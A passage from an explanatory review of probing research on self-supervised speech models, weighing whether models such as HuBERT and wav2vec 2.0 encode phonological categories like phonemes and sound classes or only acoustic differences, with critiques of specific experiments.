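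Removing a class cleanly would also be difficult. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compares ways of finding and erasing the part of HuBERT's vectors that identifies phones. The best method, LEACE, guarantees that a linear probe can recover no phone information from the vectors LEACE was fitted on, but a good deal remained in new data. The simpler subtraction in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* was also incomplete.

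Even if the information that a sound is a nasal is completely removed at that sound's position, later layers might recover it from the vectors for neighbouring phones, if those vectors also encode it in a different direction. A small rise in word errors would then not rule out that the recogniser uses nasals as a class.

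## Whether the models hold phonological categories or only acoustic differences

If removing the direction for nasals from a recogniser increased its word errors, that direction might still represent only the low murmur that all nasals share. On the third view, most probe results reflect only acoustic differences of this kind.

The models may encode only acoustic differences between vowels, stops and fricatives. These classes already differ plainly on a spectrogram, and they were harder to identify from DeepSpeech2's recurrent layers. Martin and colleagues also found that a probe can separate consonants from vowels well in a HuBERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing about any language.

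A phonological category depends on a sound's role in a language, so it can group sounds that differ acoustically or separate sounds that are nearly alike. Testing for such categories requires cases where acoustic similarity doesn't match the sounds' roles. The six classes provide few of these cases because they are based mainly on manner of articulation, which also largely determines a sound's acoustics. A model that was good at detecting bursts, hiss and murmurs would therefore score well on the six classes even if it encoded no phonological categories.

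Semivowels are a partial exception. They sound much like vowels and are classed as consonants mainly because of their position in the syllable. Probes and networks often confuse them with vowels, which fits the third view.

Sound and role disagree more often for individual phonemes, and most of the relevant experiments are about those.

### The p of "speak"

Martin and colleagues used the words "peak", "speak" and "beak". Their recordings came from a database of 26,793 English words and 9,592 invented ones, all read by one speaker. They averaged HuBERT's vectors over each stop and labelled the stops in two ways.

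| Stop | Phonetic label | Phonemic label |
|---|---|---|
| p in "peak" | aspirated | /p/ |
| p in "speak" | unaspirated | /p/ |
| b in "beak" | unaspirated | /b/ |

They did the same for /t/ and /d/ and for /k/ and /g/, and averaged the results. Because a probe could get the phonemic labels right just by detecting the [s] in "speak", they added a third group of other consonants that follow an [s], such as the [k] in "ski". The probe had to separate all three groups.

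Martin and colleagues compared a HuBERT model trained on speech with one trained on other kinds of audio and one with random weights. They scored each model by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the transformer layers, both trained models scored close to 1 on both sets of labels. The random model did much worse, but still better than guessing. Martin and colleagues attribute this to its large number of dimensions, since a linear probe can separate classes more easily when the input has been randomly recombined into many numbers.

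The near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the models encode phonemes. A model trained without speech can't have learned which sounds distinguish English words, yet it also scored near-perfectly. If the three kinds of stop lie far enough apart, a linear probe can usually group any two of them against the third. It might do equally well at grouping the stops in "peak" and "beak" against the one in "speak", which matches neither set of labels. Martin and colleagues did not test that grouping.

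The extra group doesn't fully remove the [s] shortcut either. Suppose a layer encodes three acoustic facts as 0 or 1: whether the stop is aspirated (A), whether an [s] comes before it (S) and whether the lips make the closure (L). A linear probe could then score /p/ as 2A + 2S + 2L, /b/ as 1 + 2L and the extra group as 3S.

| Consonant | A | S | L | /p/ | /b/ | Extra group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
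| p in "peak" | 1 | 0 | 1 | **4** | 3 | 0 |
| p in "speak" | 0 | 1 | 1 | **4** | 3 | 3 |
| b in "beak" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 0 |
| k in "ski" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | **3** |

The highest-scoring option is always correct, although nothing in the layer marks the two kinds of p as the same. The second fact is probably available, because Choi and colleagues found that a vector also encodes features of the previous phone.

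Martin and colleagues then made the test harder by keeping only the directions along which the vectors vary most. They chose the number of directions so that a probe could still distinguish consonants from vowels and stressed vowels from unstressed ones, but couldn't detect whether a phone several places away was a vowel. This left 16 directions for the speech-trained and random models and 8 for the model trained on other audio. The speech-trained model now did best, and its lead over the random model is good evidence that training on speech helps. Its lead over the model trained on other audio is less certain because that model had half as many directions.

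In the late convolutional and early transformer layers, all three models did better on phonemic labels than on phonetic ones. Two of them can't have learned English phonemes, so this result doesn't show that the speech-trained model did. Martin and colleagues suspect that this speaker's p in "speak" doesn't sound much like the b in "beak". If so, the recordings lack the conflict between sound and phoneme that the test depends on.

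### Dropped stops in African American English

If a speaker drops the last sound of "want" and of "hand", both words end in [n]. A layer that still distinguished the two endings might be representing a /t/ or /d/ that the speaker did not pronounce. Mojarad and Tang tested for this in recordings of 156 speakers from Washington, DC, and Detroit. Their 6,760 examples cover seven consonant clusters, and speakers reduced the cluster in about half of the examples. They probed a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 model without fine-tuning and the encoder of a small Whisper model.

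Probes distinguished reduced clusters from full ones, typically with 70 to 80% accuracy. They distinguished /nt/ from /nd/ much more accurately, with peaks of 93 to 96%, and a probe trained only on the nasals of reduced clusters did about as well as one trained on full clusters. Mojarad and Tang conclude that the models encode a reduced cluster as a systematic variant of the full one.

However, they tested all these probes on full clusters, in which the speaker had pronounced the stop. The 93 to 96% therefore shows that something which distinguishes the reduced nasals in training also distinguishes full clusters. It doesn't measure how often a probe recovers a missing /t/ or /d/. The result is still meaningful, because a probe couldn't learn the distinction from reduced nasals that were all alike.

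The difference could be in the sound. English speakers tend to shorten a vowel and a nasal before a voiceless stop, and some of this shortening may remain when they drop the stop. Mojarad and Tang found that a probe could predict quite well from the first consonant of a cluster whether the speaker had reduced the cluster, and that it did better when given more of that consonant. They take this as a sign of coarticulation, the overlap between the movements for neighbouring sounds. But the models had processed the whole utterance before the researchers selected the vectors for the first consonant, so those vectors could also contain information about a later stop. Mojarad and Tang did not report a probe on the spectrogram, which would have shown how well the sound alone predicts reduction.

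The probe could also be recognising words, because the same words could occur in both the training and test data, and every example of "want" has the same underlying cluster. Mojarad and Tang's cap on the number of examples per word doesn't remove this shortcut. Word identity is easy to read from the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0, and the model restored masked consonants better in real words than in invented ones.

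This would also explain why the two tasks differ so much in accuracy. Knowing that the word is "want" settles whether the cluster is /nt/ or /nd/, but hardly helps determine whether this speaker pronounced the t. Mojarad and Tang attribute the difference to reduced clusters staying close to full ones in the models' vectors, with no sharp boundary between them. Errors in the labels may also contribute, since a forced aligner classified the clusters as reduced or full.

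Mojarad and Tang's check with shuffled labels can't detect this shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between a word and its label. Hewitt and Liang's control task could detect it if every example of a word were given the same random label. A simpler option would be to test the probe on words that weren't in its training data.

### One sound in different surroundings

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the sound the same and changing what surrounds it. In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) made series of 11 synthetic sounds that change gradually from [l] to [r]. English words can begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr", so listeners tend to hear an ambiguous sound as [r] after [t] and as [l] after [s].

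The researchers measured how close a layer's vector X for the ambiguous sound was to its vectors for a clear [r] and a clear [l]:

$$\text{sim}(X, R) = 1 - \frac{D(X, R)}{D(X, R) + D(X, L)}$$

D is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). The result is 1 if X matches the clear [r], 0 if it matches the clear [l] and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. In a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned to output letters, the preference after a t switched to r at the fourth step, but after an s it didn't switch until the sixth. The effect began around the fourth transformer layer. It was weaker in the same model before fine-tuning, and absent in models that had random weights or were trained on environmental sound.

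This comes much closer to the criterion than the aspiration test, because the models place similar sounds differently according to a rule of English. But a model could do this by learning that r-like sounds often follow a t, without having separate categories for the two. The effect may also not extend to other kinds of sound. Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, ran a similar test on two Mandarin tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words. Listeners adjust for how the previous tone raises or lowers the pitch. By the same similarity measure, a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on Mandarin without text did not adjust, and fine-tuning produced only small shifts.

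Trained probes did detect some effect of the previous tone in both versions. Kirby and colleagues say that high probe accuracy shows that a category is "accessible" in a layer, which is a weaker claim than that the model encodes it.

Assimilation is a better test because the sound matches one phoneme but the word contains another. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* used recordings in which a speaker deliberately said "cleam pan" for "clean pan". When the recogniser still wrote "clean", probes identified the sound as /m/ in the early and middle layers and as /n/ in the later ones. Before fine-tuning on text, the model had a similar pattern in all but its final layers, so spelling can't fully explain it.

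The recogniser corrected such changes more often before a [p], which can cause them, than before the [s] of "spoon", which can't. But it still corrected 40% of the changes that the next sound couldn't have caused, presumably because "cleam" isn't a word. When both readings were words, as with "rum" and "run", it mostly wrote what the speaker had said. In one pair of recordings, changing the early layers' activations for the first sound of the next word was enough to turn "thim" into "thin". At least in that pair, then, the recogniser used the neighbouring sound to choose between phonemes. This is the best evidence of phonology in these models, though it concerns distinctions within a sound class.

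### What changes with the language

A category that depends on a sound's role should also differ between languages. Hindi, unlike English, distinguishes words by aspiration and by whether a stop is dental (tongue on the teeth) or retroflex (tongue curled back). In *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities*, Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues (2024) probed an English wav2vec 2.0 model and a version trained further on 4,200 hours of Hindi.

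At the best layer for aspiration, the Hindi model was 25% more accurate than the English one at telling aspirated Hindi sounds from unaspirated ones, as expected if it had learned that aspiration matters. Yet both models distinguished dental from retroflex stops well, with no clear difference between the models, although of the two languages only Hindi has that contrast. English-speaking learners of Hindi, however, find aspiration relatively easy and the dental and retroflex stops hard.

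So the training language affects what a probe can read, but the effect doesn't consistently follow which contrasts the language uses. The Hindi model had also heard many more aspirated sounds. Millet and Dunbar (2022), in *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?*, found even less effect of language when they compared models with French and English listeners. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT seemed to arrange speech sounds in a universal way, while recognisers trained on phone labels better matched how a listener's native language influences perception.

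### The endings of "lips" and "bays"

English speakers pronounce the plural ending as [s] in "lips", [z] in "dogs" and a short vowel plus [z] in "dishes", depending on the sound before it. All three forms have the same role. The verb ending in "runs" follows the same pronunciation rule. Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, asked whether a model adapted to recognise words treats these endings alike.

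One study trained a linear projection of wav2vec 2.0's vectors that moves recordings of the same word together and different words apart. It then tested analogies such as "lip is to lips as cheese is to cheeses". Each test ranks all 334,008 recorded words by their distance from the calculated vector, and the best possible rank for the right answer is 0. When the first pair is chosen at random, the right answer's average rank is about 94,000.

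After the projection, it hardly mattered which of the three pronunciations the first pair had. Going from a noun to a verb or back worsened the average rank by only 7, compared with 35 in the original vectors. The analogies even worked for pairs such as "though" and "those", where the last sound isn't a grammatical ending. The projected vectors therefore don't mark a plural or a verb form as such.

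They also don't mark just any final hiss. When the step from "lip" to "lips" was applied to "bay", the result was nearly always closer to "bays", which follows the English rule, than to "base", which simply adds an [s]. In most of the 35 similar word sets tested, the result followed the rule every time.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the geometry follows a regular pattern in English words that cuts across phonological units, rather than tracking those units directly. The pattern groups different sounds, which is evidence against a purely acoustic account. It's hardly evidence for phonemes, though, because English needs separate /s/ and /z/ to distinguish "sip" from "zip". The projection also learned from word labels. Without the projection, wav2vec 2.0's vectors remained sensitive to which sound the speaker had actually pronounced, as the third view would predict.

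### Phones that no longer compete within their class

If a layer groups nasals as a class, [n] should be the most likely mistake for an [m]. Ten Bosch, Bentum and Boves (2023), in *Phonemic competition in end-to-end ASR models*, tested this in a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 model, before and after they fine-tuned it to output Dutch phones. For each frame, they looked at the phone that a probe rated second most probable.

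The probe's accuracy at identifying phones rose from 69% at the last convolutional layer to 94% at the top layer before fine-tuning and 98% after it. The 98% figure is almost guaranteed, because the probe's labels were the fine-tuned model's own output. Meanwhile, the probe's second choice became less likely to belong to the same sound class as its first, especially in the higher layers after fine-tuning. In the middle layers, the two choices still often shared a class for stops, nasals and fricatives, but much less often for high vowels and low vowels.

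The researchers also removed the winning phone's probability, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and compared the result with two artificial distributions. One favoured the other phones in the winner's class, and the other a random set of phones. The first was clearly the better match in most layers, but the two matched about equally well at the top of the fine-tuned model.

The probe's confidence may partly explain this. If it gives [m] a probability of 99.9%, the rescaled distribution shows how it divides the remaining 0.1% among the other phones, which may be mostly noise. The classes are still easy to read from the top layer, even though that layer no longer seems to keep members of a class close together. Ten Bosch and colleagues call this a potential paradox, but it follows naturally from training that only rewards telling phones apart.

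### Gradual features

A category seems to require a boundary, but some features in these models change gradually. *Are Articulatory Feature Overlaps Shrouded in Speech Embeddings?* (Shams, Gessinger and colleagues, 2024) examines how [s] changes to [sh] in phrases such as "gas shortage". The researchers trained separate probes for place, manner and voicing on the ninth layer of wav2vec 2.0 and applied them to 48 TIMIT recordings. They then aligned the recordings in time and grouped them by the probes' output.

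In one group of 19, the probability of [s]'s place of articulation fell over several frames while that of [sh] rose. In another group of eight, which included "takes Sheila", the place stayed at the back of the mouth, where the [k] was made, for two frames after the manner changed from stop to fricative. Shams and colleagues relate these patterns to Articulatory Phonology, a theory in which speech consists of overlapping movements rather than separate sounds in a row.

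The gradual change from [s] to [sh] may partly result from averaging. If ten recordings each switched abruptly, three at one frame, four at the next and three at the one after that, the average probability of [s] would fall from 100% to 70%, 30% and 0%. Aligning the recordings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The probability also measures the probe's confidence, not how far the tongue has moved.

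The edits to WavLM's vectors raise the same question about features. Choi and colleagues conclude that the model encodes features as a continuum rather than as purely binary distinctions, because the resynthesised sound changed by degrees. This may be compatible with phonological categories, since many phonologists treat a feature as two-valued when it distinguishes words and as a scale when it describes pronunciation. Articulatory Phonology goes further and treats degree and timing as part of the phonology itself. A scale can also have a boundary. In the series from [l] to [r], the preference measured in the vectors changed gradually, but the recogniser switched letters only once, near the middle.

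The gradual change is also weak evidence about how WavLM arranges natural speech, because Choi and colleagues chose the size of each step, and a vocoder's output will usually change gradually when the edit does. Measuring where naturally spoken sounds fall along the stridency direction would be more useful. Two tight clusters with little between them would suggest a category, provided they were further apart than the same sounds are in the spectrogram.
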